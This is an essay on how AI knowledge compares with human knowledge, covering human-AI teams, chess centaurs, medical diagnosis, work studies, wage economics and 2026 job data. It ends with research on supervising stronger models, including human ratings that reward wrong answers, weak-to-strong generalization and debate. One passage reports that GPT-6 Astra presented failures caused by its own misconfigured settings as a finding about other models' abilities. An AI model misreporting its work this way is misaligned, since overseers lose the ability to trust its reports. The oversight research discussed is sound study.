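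An AI system also does not have to keep to one set of axioms. Mathematicians sometimes adopt a new axiom because it leads to fruitful results, and a machine could do the same, with the same risk of choosing badly. The theorems rule out a single method that answers every question of a certain kind, but a program could still answer correctly in nearly every case that people care about.

Limits on computation matter more in practice. A plan with 300 yes-or-no choices has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible versions, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. If the only way to find the best plan is to try every version, a computer twice as fast can handle just one more choice in the same time. Better methods exist for many such problems, and AI may find more of them, but where none exists, the limit is permanent for both people and machines.

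### Who decides what is worth knowing?

No system could learn every truth, because there are infinitely many, but most are trivial. Hardly anyone would want to know exactly how many leaves a particular oak had last Tuesday, for example. Whether a truth is worth knowing depends on what somebody is trying to do.

Suppose a farmer can plant a crop that earns 100 in a wet year and 20 in a dry one, or another that always earns 60, and wet and dry years are equally likely. Without a forecast, either crop earns 60 on average. If she knew the weather in advance, she would plant the first crop in wet years and the second in dry ones, and earn 80 on average, so the forecast is worth 20 to her. But if she needs only 50 to feed her family and doesn't care about earning more, the second crop is always enough and the forecast is worth nothing. The value of the forecast therefore depends on her purpose,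 even when the weather and the crops stay the same.

Once someone has a purpose, AI can help work out which facts would serve it, and may do this better than that person could. It can also point out that two of someone's aims conflict, or predict that they will regret one of them. Whether AI could determine which purposes people should have depends on an old philosophical dispute over whether some aims are objectively better than others. If some are, a system that reasons better than people might discover which ones, although people would have difficulty checking its answer. If aims depend instead on what people care about, AI could learn a person's aims in great detail, but that person could still change their mind.

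A person's aims may also change because of what she learns. Someone who studies soil to improve a harvest may become fascinated by the fungi in it and want answers to questions she had never thought of. The list of everything worth knowing would therefore keep growing as AI worked through it, as long as anyone was still curious.

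## When do people and AI do better together than AI alone?

People who know less than an AI system can still improve its work if they catch mistakes it misses. In the strict sense, complementarity means that people and AI do better together than either would alone. If an AI system diagnoses 90 per cent of patients correctly and a doctor diagnoses 80 per cent, they show complementarity only if together they get more than 90 per cent right.

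Showing that people do better with AI than without it is much easier than showing that they improve on AI alone. A doctor whose diagnostic accuracy rises from 80 to 86 per cent when she consults an AI system has gained from it, but if the system is more accurate than that on its own, accepting all its diagnoses would be better still for her patients. Her improvement is a good reason to use the system, but it doesn't show that she adds anything to its accuracy. Reports that AI makes people better or faster at their work often show only this kind of improvement.

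### Different mistakes, and knowing whom to trust

A team can beat its better member only if the two make different mistakes. If the doctor misses every case that the AI misses, and ten more besides, she can't correct any of its errors. Suppose instead that their errors are independent, so she is right 80 per cent of the time whether or not the AI is. Out of 100 patients, the typical result would be:

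| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 72 | 18 |
| AI wrong | 8 | 2 |

For 26 of the patients, exactly one of them is right, so the team also has to know whom to trust. If it picks the right side in a share q of these cases, its overall accuracy is

0.72 + 0.26q

The team's accuracy is above 0.90 only if q is more than 0.18/0.26, or about 69 per cent. Tossing a coin would give the team an accuracy of 85 per cent, which is better than the doctor alone but worse than the AI alone.

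How well the doctor judges her own reliability therefore matters as much as her medical knowledge. Suppose she overrules the AI whenever she feels sure. If she feels sure in six of the eight cases where only she is right, and in three of the 18 where only the AI is right, she corrects six of the AI's errors and introduces three of her own, and the team is right in 93 per cent of cases. If she is overconfident and feels sure in nine of the 18, the team is right in only 87 per cent.

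Her task gets harder as the AI improves. The next table keeps the doctor at 80 per cent, with independent errors.

| AI's accuracy alone | How often the team must pick the right side | Best possible team |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | more than 50% | 96% |
| 90% | more than 69% | 98% |
| 95% | more than 83% | 99% |
| 99% | more than 96% | 99.8% |

If the AI were right 99 per cent of the time, the doctor could correct it for about eight patients in 1,000, but she could also wrongly overrule it for 198 others. A sensible doctor might then stop checking its diagnoses, even though she could have caught some of its mistakes.

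When a verifier can check the answer, nobody has to decide whether to trust the person or the AI. A proof checker, for example, accepts a valid argument whoever suggested it, so a mathematician can help by having a useful idea that the AI lacks, as Levent Alpöge apparently did with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. His mistaken ideas could waste time, but they couldn't make a false proof pass.

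When the judgements are numbers, averaging them also avoids the problem. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reports that strict complementarity, which it calls "synergy", is well documented when researchers combine independent human and AI judgements statistically. Researchers understand much less about when it occurs if people see the AI's output and decide what to do with it.

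Forecasting shows why averaging works. If two forecasters give an event probabilities f₁ and f₂, the Brier score of their average forecast is the average of their two scores minus

(f₁ − f₂)²/4

Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 60 per cent chance, another gives it 80, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10, while a forecast of 70 per cent has a squared error of 0.09. Two forecasters with equal records will therefore score better by averaging their forecasts, unless they always agree. The professionals and bots that nearly tied on Metaculus in the summer of 2026 would probably have done better as one team.

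This advantage also shrinks as AI pulls ahead. If the AI averages 0.15 and the people 0.17, a simple average of their forecasts matches the AI only when the two forecasts typically differ by about 20 percentage points. Giving the people less weight can keep their forecasts useful for longer, but someone has to work out the right weight from past results.

### What 106 experiments found

In most experiments, people see the AI's suggestion and make the final decision themselves. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared each team with the human or the AI alone, whichever did better, and measured the difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary.

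| Type of result | Average difference between the team and its better member |
|---|---|
| All results | −0.23 |
| Making decisions | −0.27 |
| Creating content | +0.19 |
| People better than AI when alone | +0.46 |
| AI better than people when alone | −0.54 |

On average, the teams did worse than their better member but 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone. AI therefore improved people's results, but adding people usually led to worse results than the AI got alone. The comparison with the better member is slightly unfair to the teams, because choosing that member after seeing the scores rewards luck as well as skill. But luck can't easily explain why the results depended so much on whether people or AI did better alone.

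In one of the experiments, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. If the errors of people and AI were independent, people chose the correct answer in about 60 per cent of the cases where they and the AI disagreed, but needed about 69 per cent to beat the AI alone. In another experiment, people identified birds in photographs. People alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. On the same assumption, people chose correctly in about 86 per cent of disagreements and needed about 61 per cent to beat people working alone.

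Clark (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, concludes that people who are bad at a task are also bad at supervising an AI that does it. This is plausible, because recognising a mistake often takes the same knowledge as avoiding it. For example, someone who can't tell fake reviews from real ones has little basis for judging when an AI has misclassified one.

Teams of people and AI may do better at creative work than at decisions because they can divide the work. In a decision, the person can usually only accept or reject the AI's answer. Someone writing a speech can choose the message, let the AI draft it, rewrite the opening and ask for a shorter ending, so each can do the parts they do best. But only about a tenth of the results concerned creative work, and the teams' average gain over their better member working alone was too uncertain to rule out zero. The evidence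 that creative teams did better than decision-making teams is stronger.

Most of these experiments tested systems much weaker than the chatbots of 2026, and AI alone probably now does better at many tasks where people then had the advantage. If nothing else had changed, human involvement in decisions would now look worse than it did in 2024.

People could get better at working with AI through practice. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* argues that researchers should pay more attention to how people learn while working with AI. A doctor who later finds out which diagnoses were right can learn, for example, that the AI is reliable on rashes but poor on back pain. Participants in an experiment can't learn this if they see 40 cases in an afternoon and never find out the answers. However, if a company replaces its model every few months, what the doctor has learned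 can quickly go out of date.

### How long did people help chess programs?

In chess, people could once beat programs, then teams of people and programs could beat either alone, and now programs seem to need no help. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The next year Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which each could consult a computer. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid games without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. The computers had removed much of Kasparov's advantage, which came partly from calculating long sequences of moves without error.

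Chess players call a team of a person and a program a centaur. In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament in which people could use any computers they liked. Several grandmasters took part with strong machines, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three ordinary computers. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Garry Kasparov credited their skill at directing the machines to look deeply into particular positions. He concluded that weak players with computers and a good method could beat both a strong computer alone and strong players who used their computers less well.

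Both conditions for complementarity held at the time. Programs rarely missed a short tactical sequence, but they often misjudged slow plans whose results lay beyond the moves they could examine. People were better at planning and worse at calculating. The amateurs could also work out which judgment to trust by comparing several programs and giving them more time where it mattered. They contributed mainly by managing the computers, since either amateur would have lost badly to the grandmasters without a computer.

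Centaurs still had an advantage in 2014, when they won 53 games in a freestyle tournament and programs playing alone won 42, according to Kevin Kelly's *The Inevitable* (2016). In 2017 a program playing alone won a major freestyle event. Humans therefore seem to have stopped adding anything at this kind of chess between about 2014 and 2017, though there were too few tournaments to date the change precisely. Programs have since become much stronger, partly by adopting neural networks like those AlphaZero used.

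Correspondence chess gives people the best remaining chance to help a program play better, because players have days for each move and the main international federation lets them use programs. Nearly all the games in recent world championship finals have been draws. Some players may still help by choosing which lines a program examines, but strong programs make so few losing mistakes that this rarely changes a result. People might also help in ways too small to detect.

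In chess, teams of people and machines remained useful for nearly two decades after a machine beat the world champion. That period could be shorter in other fields. Chess programs improved gradually at one narrow task, whereas the forecasting bots on Metaculus almost caught up with the professionals in about a year. People may also keep a role for longer in work that has less exact rules than chess and no clear winner.

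### Doctors and diagnosis

AI has already outperformed some doctors on difficult diagnoses. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports a test of MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates several AI agents to work like a panel of doctors. The agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per cent of the time. Physicians scored 36 per cent with textbooks and internet search, and 22 per cent without them. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80 per cent and the physicians 47 per cent.

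The physicians were generalists working alone, but a hospital would normally refer the hardest cases to specialists or a team. Much of the system's accuracy also came from the language models it used, and it did best with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation didn't establish what would happen to patients. The gap is too large to dismiss, but these are good reasons not to conclude that AI is better than hospitals.

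These results compare AI with physicians and don't show how well they would do together, but the earlier arithmetic gives a rough idea. If errors on the hardest cases were independent, the physicians with references would be right in about 36 per cent of the cases the AI missed. A team that chose the right answer whenever either had it would then reach 89 per cent. To beat the AI, a team would have to choose correctly in more than about 90 per cent of the cases where only one of them was right, or about 82 per cent for the emergency cases. Cases that are hard for AI are probably often hard for physicians too, so physicians might correct even fewer of the AI's errors.

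In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through written cases with either the usual reference materials alone or those materials plus GPT-4. The typical score was 74 per cent without GPT-4 and 76 per cent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who didn't have it. The physicians who had GPT-4 hardly benefited from a tool that diagnosed better than they did, so they evidently didn't know when to follow it. The trial was small and the model is now several generations old, but physicians would lose even more by ignoring a better model.

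Results from breast cancer screening are more encouraging. Karin Dembrower and colleagues (2023) studied 55,581 women in Stockholm whose scans were each read by two radiologists and an AI system.

| Who read the scans | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 |

The radiologists and the AI missed different cancers. Any scan that a reader flagged went to a further discussion among radiologists, so no one had to decide immediately whom to trust. Under a rule like this, adding readers will almost always find more cancers, so a higher number found doesn't by itself show that people and AI complement each other. A hospital also has to count the healthy women it calls back for more tests. Still, a missed cancer usually does more harm than an unnecessary discussion, so a second reader can be worth having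 even if the first is better.

Microsoft plans to test its system at the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) reports that the study will compare the system's recommendations with those of the hospital's doctors. To learn whether doctors and the AI do better together than either does alone, researchers would also need to know how well the doctors do after seeing the recommendations, and how patients would have fared if the hospital had followed the AI alone. It is hard to test the AI alone ethically until people have good reason to trust it.

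### What people still contribute at work

Experiments on software and research work often leave out AI working alone, because until recently it couldn't finish most of the tasks. Those experiments can only measure how much AI helps people, and the results have varied. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that experienced open-source developers took about 20 per cent longer to finish tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025.

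METR then began a larger study with newer tools, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they no longer trust its results. Many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do any of their work without AI. If these developers benefited most from AI, the study would underestimate the benefit. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

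METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the first problem by giving everyone AI. People had eight hours of active working time to make a program for training a model run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level the others reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. The better model clearly made the teams faster, but because both groups combined people with AI, the whole improvement could have come from the model. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that the people added anything.

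In principle, a person who knows when to use AI should do better than the person or the AI would alone. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a hypothetical curve METR drew for such teams, which lies above the curves for people alone and AI alone. METR warned that real teams might not achieve this, since some of its earlier participants had done worse with AI than without it.

Epoch AI tested whether AI could do its employees' work without human help. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task.

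*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models met 65 per cent of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee. That doesn't mean they did 65 per cent of the work, because the requirements they met may have been the easier ones. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of their work if an employee had submitted it.

GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. An experienced researcher would probably have found so many empty answers suspicious and checked the settings. In another task, Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphics to follow, while an Epoch designer made a clean and simple one.

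The second round, in November, tested six newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of standard AI tests. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempt and struggle to pick out the most important findings.

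People at Epoch still did much of the work of judging which questions to ask, whether a surprising result was real and which findings mattered. Neither round tested people and AI as a team, but the conditions for them to do better together look fairly good, because the models made mistakes that an employee could recognise. However, the models preferred their own output even when a person had done better, so a team that let the model choose between the two would often discard the person's work.

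Whether such a team is worthwhile also depends on how long the person takes to find the AI's mistakes. Suppose an employee takes eight hours to write a report. If she can check and fix an AI draft in three hours, the team produces equally good work in less than half the time. But if the draft contains a hidden error like the one in GPT-6 Astra's experiment, she might need ten hours to trace it, and writing the report herself would have been faster. Similar delays may explain why experienced developers were slower when they used the AI tools of early 2025.

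The Remote Labor Index also suggests that AI alone still does most paid work less well than professionals. The test uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and evaluators compare each AI result with one that a professional was paid to produce. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 15.8 per cent of the projects. When the test was first released, the best system did so on only 2.5 per cent, so the share is rising quickly.

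As AI improves, it may take over some tasks in a job while people remain essential to others. Epoch removed one task, making a basic chart, from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Hong and colleagues expect people to hand over more tasks as AI reaches the required standard, but when a model meets only 90 per cent of the requirements, somebody still has to find and fix the rest.

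## Would people keep a role if AI were better at everything?

People could keep a useful role even if AI outdid them at every task, because an AI system that spends an hour on one task can't spend that hour on another. Economists say that whoever gives up the least other output to do a task has a comparative advantage in it, even if someone else does it better. David Ricardo used this idea in 1817 to explain why a country can gain by trading with another that is more productive in everything.

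### What comparative advantage guarantees

Suppose an AI system and a person can each spend an hour either writing reports or making designs.

| | Reports per hour | Designs per hour | Designs given up for each report |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Person | 4 | 5 | 1.25 |

Suppose a company needs four reports an hour. If the AI system writes them, it takes 24 minutes and can make 60 designs in the rest of the hour. The person makes five more, for a total of 65. If the person writes the reports instead, the AI system can make 100 designs. The company gets the same reports and 35 more designs, even though the AI system writes reports two and a half times as fast as the person does.

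The same figures limit her pay. The company can get four reports from 24 minutes of AI time, so it won't pay her more for an hour than those 24 minutes cost. If an hour of AI time costs $20, she can earn at most $8 an hour. If it falls to $1, she can earn at most 40 cents. Writing reports is still a better option for her than making designs, because an hour of design work would save only three minutes of AI time, but she can't live on 40 cents an hour. Farm horses could still pull ploughs after tractors arrived, but their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them.

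The cost of an hour of AI depends on how scarce AI is. If every system is busy and each design sells for $3, an hour of AI is worth $300 and the person could earn up to $120. Once the company can rent as many systems as it likes, it no longer has to give up designs to get reports. The price of an hour of AI then falls towards the cost of running a system, and so does the most she could earn. Comparative advantage therefore ensures that people are useful while AI is scarce, but it doesn't guarantee them any particular wage.

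Working with people also takes effort. The economists Benzell and Fradkin discuss a common comparison, that people are to advanced AI as ants are to people, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* Some argue that AI would still gain from trading with people because its time always has other uses, but people don't hire ants, partly because they can't tell them what to do. If the AI system had to spend 24 minutes of every hour explaining and correcting the person's reports, hiring her would save it no time.

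### What happens as computing power grows

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out what happens to wages if computing power keeps growing. He assumes that with enough computing power, AI can do all economically valuable work, including physical work through machines. Some of this work is a bottleneck, meaning that the economy can't keep growing without more of it. He suggests energy production and food as examples. Other work, such as crafts or hospitality, is supplementary, meaning that the economy can grow without more of it.

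If a design is useless without a report, it may at first make sense for AI to make all the designs and for people to write all the reports. But the number of people hardly changes, so as AI systems multiply, they produce more designs than people can write reports for. Some of the systems then have to write reports too, and from then on nobody will pay a person more for a report than an AI system would cost. Restrepo proves that AI eventually takes on all bottleneck work in this way, though people may still do some of it.

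The wage for an hour of bottleneck work then settles at

W = A × C

where C is the computing power needed to replace that hour of work, and A is the value of what each unit of computing power can produce. People earn most at the task where they save the most computing power, which is why the person in the example writes reports. Supplementary work that AI leaves to people pays less than this formula gives, since otherwise it would be worth automating.

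Wages therefore stop rising while the economy keeps growing, and workers' share of total income falls towards zero. Restrepo estimates that a human brain performs up to 10¹⁸ operations a second, or roughly 10²⁸ for everyone alive. He puts the world's existing computers at only 10²¹, but they might eventually reach 10⁵⁴. If computing power doubled every year, computers would match all human brains in about 16 years at 10¹⁶ operations a second per brain, or about 23 years at 10¹⁸.

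A tiny share of a much larger economy can still be a good income. Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without AI, work as they used to and produce as much as before. But the total can rise while many individuals lose. The argument also assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. People in the zone would need land and energy, and data centre operators might outbid them for both. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of such resources and that combined income from wages and land would still rise, though that wouldn't help someone who owns no land.

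### Could people live on the tasks AI can't do?

Until AI can do everything, the tasks it can't do may become more valuable. Suppose a building plan takes nine hours of drawing and one hour of site inspection, so ten people can finish one plan an hour. If AI does the drawing at almost no cost, the same ten people can all inspect sites and finish ten plans an hour. Each person now produces ten times as much, and wages can rise if customers want that many plans. If customers want only three an hour, seven of the inspectors have nothing to do. If AI later learns to inspect sites too, all ten have to compete with it on price.

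In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model a whole economy this way. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform every task people can. They divide work into very small tasks, rank these by how much computing power a machine needs to do them, and let machines take over harder tasks over time. Displaced workers move into the remaining tasks, and wages fall once there are more than enough people to do them. Investment in machines pushes wages up again, because producing more from the automated tasks makes the remaining ones more valuable.

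| Scenario | Tasks left for people | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Some always remain, as machines take over a steady fraction each period | Rise indefinitely |
| Baseline AGI | None after 20 years | Rise at first, then collapse |
| Aggressive AGI | None after 5 years | Collapse |
| Early burst of automation | A long tail of harder tasks remains | Collapse, then recover and rise with output |

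In the baseline scenario of *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), wages collapse before AI can do everything. A few tasks that only people can do are therefore not enough to protect wages. There must also be enough of this work for the people who want it.

The results of these scenarios follow largely from what Korinek and Suh assume about how hard the remaining tasks are, so the scenarios are not forecasts. They think human tasks might run out because the brain has finite computing power. This is a good reason to expect that machines could eventually do everything people can, but it doesn't indicate when.

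People often reply that technology creates new jobs. Brynjolfsson (2022) notes in *The Turing Trap* that 60 per cent of people work in occupations that didn't exist in 1940. But Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs only combine old abilities in new ways. Writing instructions for a chatbot, for example, involves deciding what you want, putting it into words and judging the result, all of which people did before chatbots existed. An AI system with every human ability could do a new job as soon as somebody thought of it, so the history of new jobs is reassuring only while AI lacks some of those abilities.

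People may keep physical jobs longer than office jobs. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that it was easier to make a computer play checkers like an adult than to give it a one-year-old's perception and movement. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds this difference to Restrepo's model and finds that physical bottlenecks can preserve workers' share of income even if computing power grows without limit. But that holds only while some physical tasks still need people. Better robots, which AI might help design, could remove the bottleneck.

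### Work that people want a person to do

Customers may want a person to do some work even if a machine would do it better. Chess programs have been stronger than any grandmaster for about two decades, but people still follow the world championship. Societies may also decide to reserve certain jobs for people, such as priest and judge. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even when AI is technically able to do everything.

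Restrepo doubts that a human touch is irreplaceable. He asks whether you would still insist on a human therapist if an AI system were as good as the world's best, knew you perfectly and was available at any time. He also asks whether anyone would deny a sick child better treatment because it came from a machine. The second example is convincing, because parents want the child to recover and care much less about who provides the cure. The argument is harder to apply where the person is part of what people value. Parents at their daughter's piano recital wouldn't accept a machine in her place, however well it played. No amount of computing power can replace the person in work like this, so Restrepo's limit on wages doesn't apply.

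Demand for work done by people could support a lot of workers. If the economy grew tenfold and people spent a tenth of their income on work they wanted a person to do, they would spend as much on it as the whole economy produces today. But if most income went to the owners of computing power, as Restrepo expects, wages would depend on how much human service those owners wanted. The preference for people might also weaken in a generation that grew up with AI teachers, and it can't protect workers if customers can't tell whether a person did the work.

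Governments could create some of the demand for human workers. Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents on economic policy, wants to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). He thinks full employment should come before cash payments, because workers with several job offers can demand better pay and conditions.

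### Can people choose AI that complements them?

Brynjolfsson argues that society can influence whether AI replaces people or complements them. Automation has a machine do what people already do, while augmentation lets people do things they couldn't do before. Wealth could still be shared widely in an automated economy, but people whose work nobody needed would have little power to insist on their share. In what Brynjolfsson calls the "Turing Trap", those people have lost their economic and political power and so have no way to improve their position.

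Brynjolfsson also thinks automation creates less value than augmentation. He imagines that Daedalus, the inventor of Greek legend, had built machines to do all the work of his time. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, clay pots and horse-drawn carts, but nothing like modern health or living standards, which depend on later inventions. New technology can increase the demand for workers. Jet engines made each pilot far more productive, and air travel grew so much that the number of pilots rose. These examples are less reassuring if AI is also better than people at inventing and flying planes, because Daedalus's machines could then have developed modern medicine themselves.

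In *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson made a similar case for directing technology towards helping workers. Autor argued in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024) that AI could let people with some training do work that now requires an elite expert. A nurse with a good diagnostic tool, for example, could treat patients who would otherwise have to wait for a doctor. But if patients could use the tool equally well themselves, it would replace the nurse's expertise. Satellite navigation had a similar effect on taxi drivers who had spent years memorising a city's streets.

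Several incentives work against augmentation. Brynjolfsson observes that researchers are drawn to copying human abilities, partly because they know the task is possible. Companies often find it easier to put a machine into an existing job than to reorganise the work, and wages are usually their largest cost. They also have less reason to train people, who may take their new skills to a competitor.

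US taxes favour automation too. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37 per cent on wages but 20 per cent on long-term capital gains. If two companies each make $1 billion in profit, but one has a thousand employees and the other has none, the first also pays payroll taxes, and its employees pay income tax. Brynjolfsson would tax both kinds of business equally. He prefers this to having officials choose which technologies to favour, because they can't reliably predict which ones will complement people.

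Keeping people working alongside AI gets more expensive as AI improves. In the experiments on human–AI teams, adding people generally made results worse when AI alone did better than people alone. A company that keeps people in such work may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. Policy can probably prolong the partnership between people and machines, which Licklider expected to be temporary. Korinek and Suh calculate that slowing automation could bring workers significant gains, but that society would give up a growing share of its output.

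### What happened to jobs by 2026

AI was not better than people at everything in 2026, so the labour market can show only how an early stage of automation affects workers. *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, published in November by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies jobs and skills, estimated that the US had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected. RAISE US is a nonprofit that aims to help workers move into new careers, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic (Boak, *AI is plowing through the workplace*, 2026).

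The estimate compares about 31.9 million actual jobs with the 33.4 million expected if growth had continued as it did from 2005 to 2019. Irwin and Brown report that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to employers not hiring people, rather than to layoffs.

The choice of years makes a large difference. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by Burning Glass's chief economist, Levanon, extends the 2015–2019 growth rate and gets about twice as many missing jobs. Neither number measures how many jobs AI removed. The November report says that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed.

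The timing also suggests that AI was not the only cause. Employment in the main white-collar industries peaked in November 2022, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). ChatGPT came out on the last day of that month, so the decline began before companies could have done much with it. Output in these industries kept growing as employment fell. AI could explain this, but companies may also have found that they didn't need everyone they had hired during the boom.

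*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) provides more direct evidence, using records from ADP, a large US payroll company. After allowing for changes affecting whole companies, the researchers found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 per cent relative to less exposed occupations. Experienced workers' employment was stable. The declines were concentrated in occupations where AI automates work instead of augmenting it, which supports the distinction in *The Turing Trap*.

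The researchers updated the study in August 2026 and found no widespread displacement of workers, but Smith (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, reports that the gap for young people had widened to 19 per cent. This doesn't mean that 19 per cent of them lost their jobs to AI. 冷眸 (2026), in *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* on the Chinese site Huxiu, relays the researchers' cautions that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that part of it began before generative AI was widespread, and that it is larger in the ADP data than in some national surveys.

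*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026), however, found no significant rise in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even counting people who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed. This could be consistent with the ADP results if graduates who couldn't get office jobs took other work.

The evidence on pay is harder to reconcile. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) found slower real wage growth in occupations that use AI heavily, but no detectable effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment changed more than pay.

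A US Census Bureau working paper, *You're (not) Hired*, found that the industries most exposed to AI hired fewer early-career workers immediately after ChatGPT's release. It also found some evidence that hiring trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic. AI has probably reduced hiring for some entry-level office jobs, but no study has reliably separated its effect from other causes.

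Fewer entry-level jobs could also make people less useful in working with AI later. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but hardly changed in the wider economy. New employees have traditionally developed judgement by doing searches, first drafts and simple tables, which companies can now give to AI. If fewer people get this practice, fewer will learn to recognise the mistakes that AI still makes.

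## Why could it be dangerous for AI to know more than people?

AI that knows more than people could be dangerous because of how people train it, what it ends up pursuing, who can use its discoveries, or what people stop learning once they can ask it. Knowledge by itself harms nobody, and most patients are safer because their doctor knows more about medicine than they do.

### Rewarding what looks right

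Developers train language models partly on human ratings, which measure how good an answer looks to the rater. If the rater understands the subject, that is close to how good the answer is. But suppose an engineer rates answers to questions beyond her expertise. She approves correct but difficult answers 60 per cent of the time, because she often can't follow them, and simple, confident, wrong answers 80 per cent of the time. Training then rewards the wrong answers more and makes them more common, though nobody intended this.

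As with majority votes, random mistakes matter much less than shared ones. Shared mistakes could lead to catastrophe only if people relied on AI answers where a mistake would do enormous damage that is hard to reverse, such as in running a country's electricity grid, and nothing else caught the mistake in time.

### Can a weak supervisor train a strong model?

One proposed remedy accepts that the supervisor will make mistakes and relies on the stronger model to learn the right lesson anyway. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with a small model in the place of people. They had the small model label examples, mistakes included, and trained the much stronger GPT-4 on those labels. They also trained GPT-4 on correct labels to see the best it could do. Their measure is the share of the gap that the student recovers:

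(student − supervisor) / (best possible − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60, the student 75 and the best possible score is 90, the student has recovered half the gap.

GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks when its supervisor was roughly as capable as GPT-2, a far weaker model. It recovered nearly 80 per cent when the researchers also rewarded it for making confident predictions. This is probably because GPT-4 had learned most of what it needed in pretraining, so the supervisor's labels only had to indicate which task to do. GPT-4 did much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, the task closest to how developers train assistants.

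Burns and colleagues point out that supervising a superhuman model would be harder. GPT-4 had read human text that showed these tasks done well, but no such text exists for superhuman work. A future model might also be very good at predicting its supervisors' mistakes, and so learn to reproduce them. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a later theoretical study, finds that the method is limited mainly by the quality of the supervisor and by excessive training, in which the student starts to fit the supervisor's mistakes, so even a stronger student needs a reasonably good supervisor.

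### Debate and AI-assisted checking

Other remedies are meant to help the supervisor judge better. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. If one model defends a long calculation that contains a mistake, the other can point to the faulty line, and the judge only has to check that line. In theory, a judge can therefore assess a calculation far too long for her to carry out.

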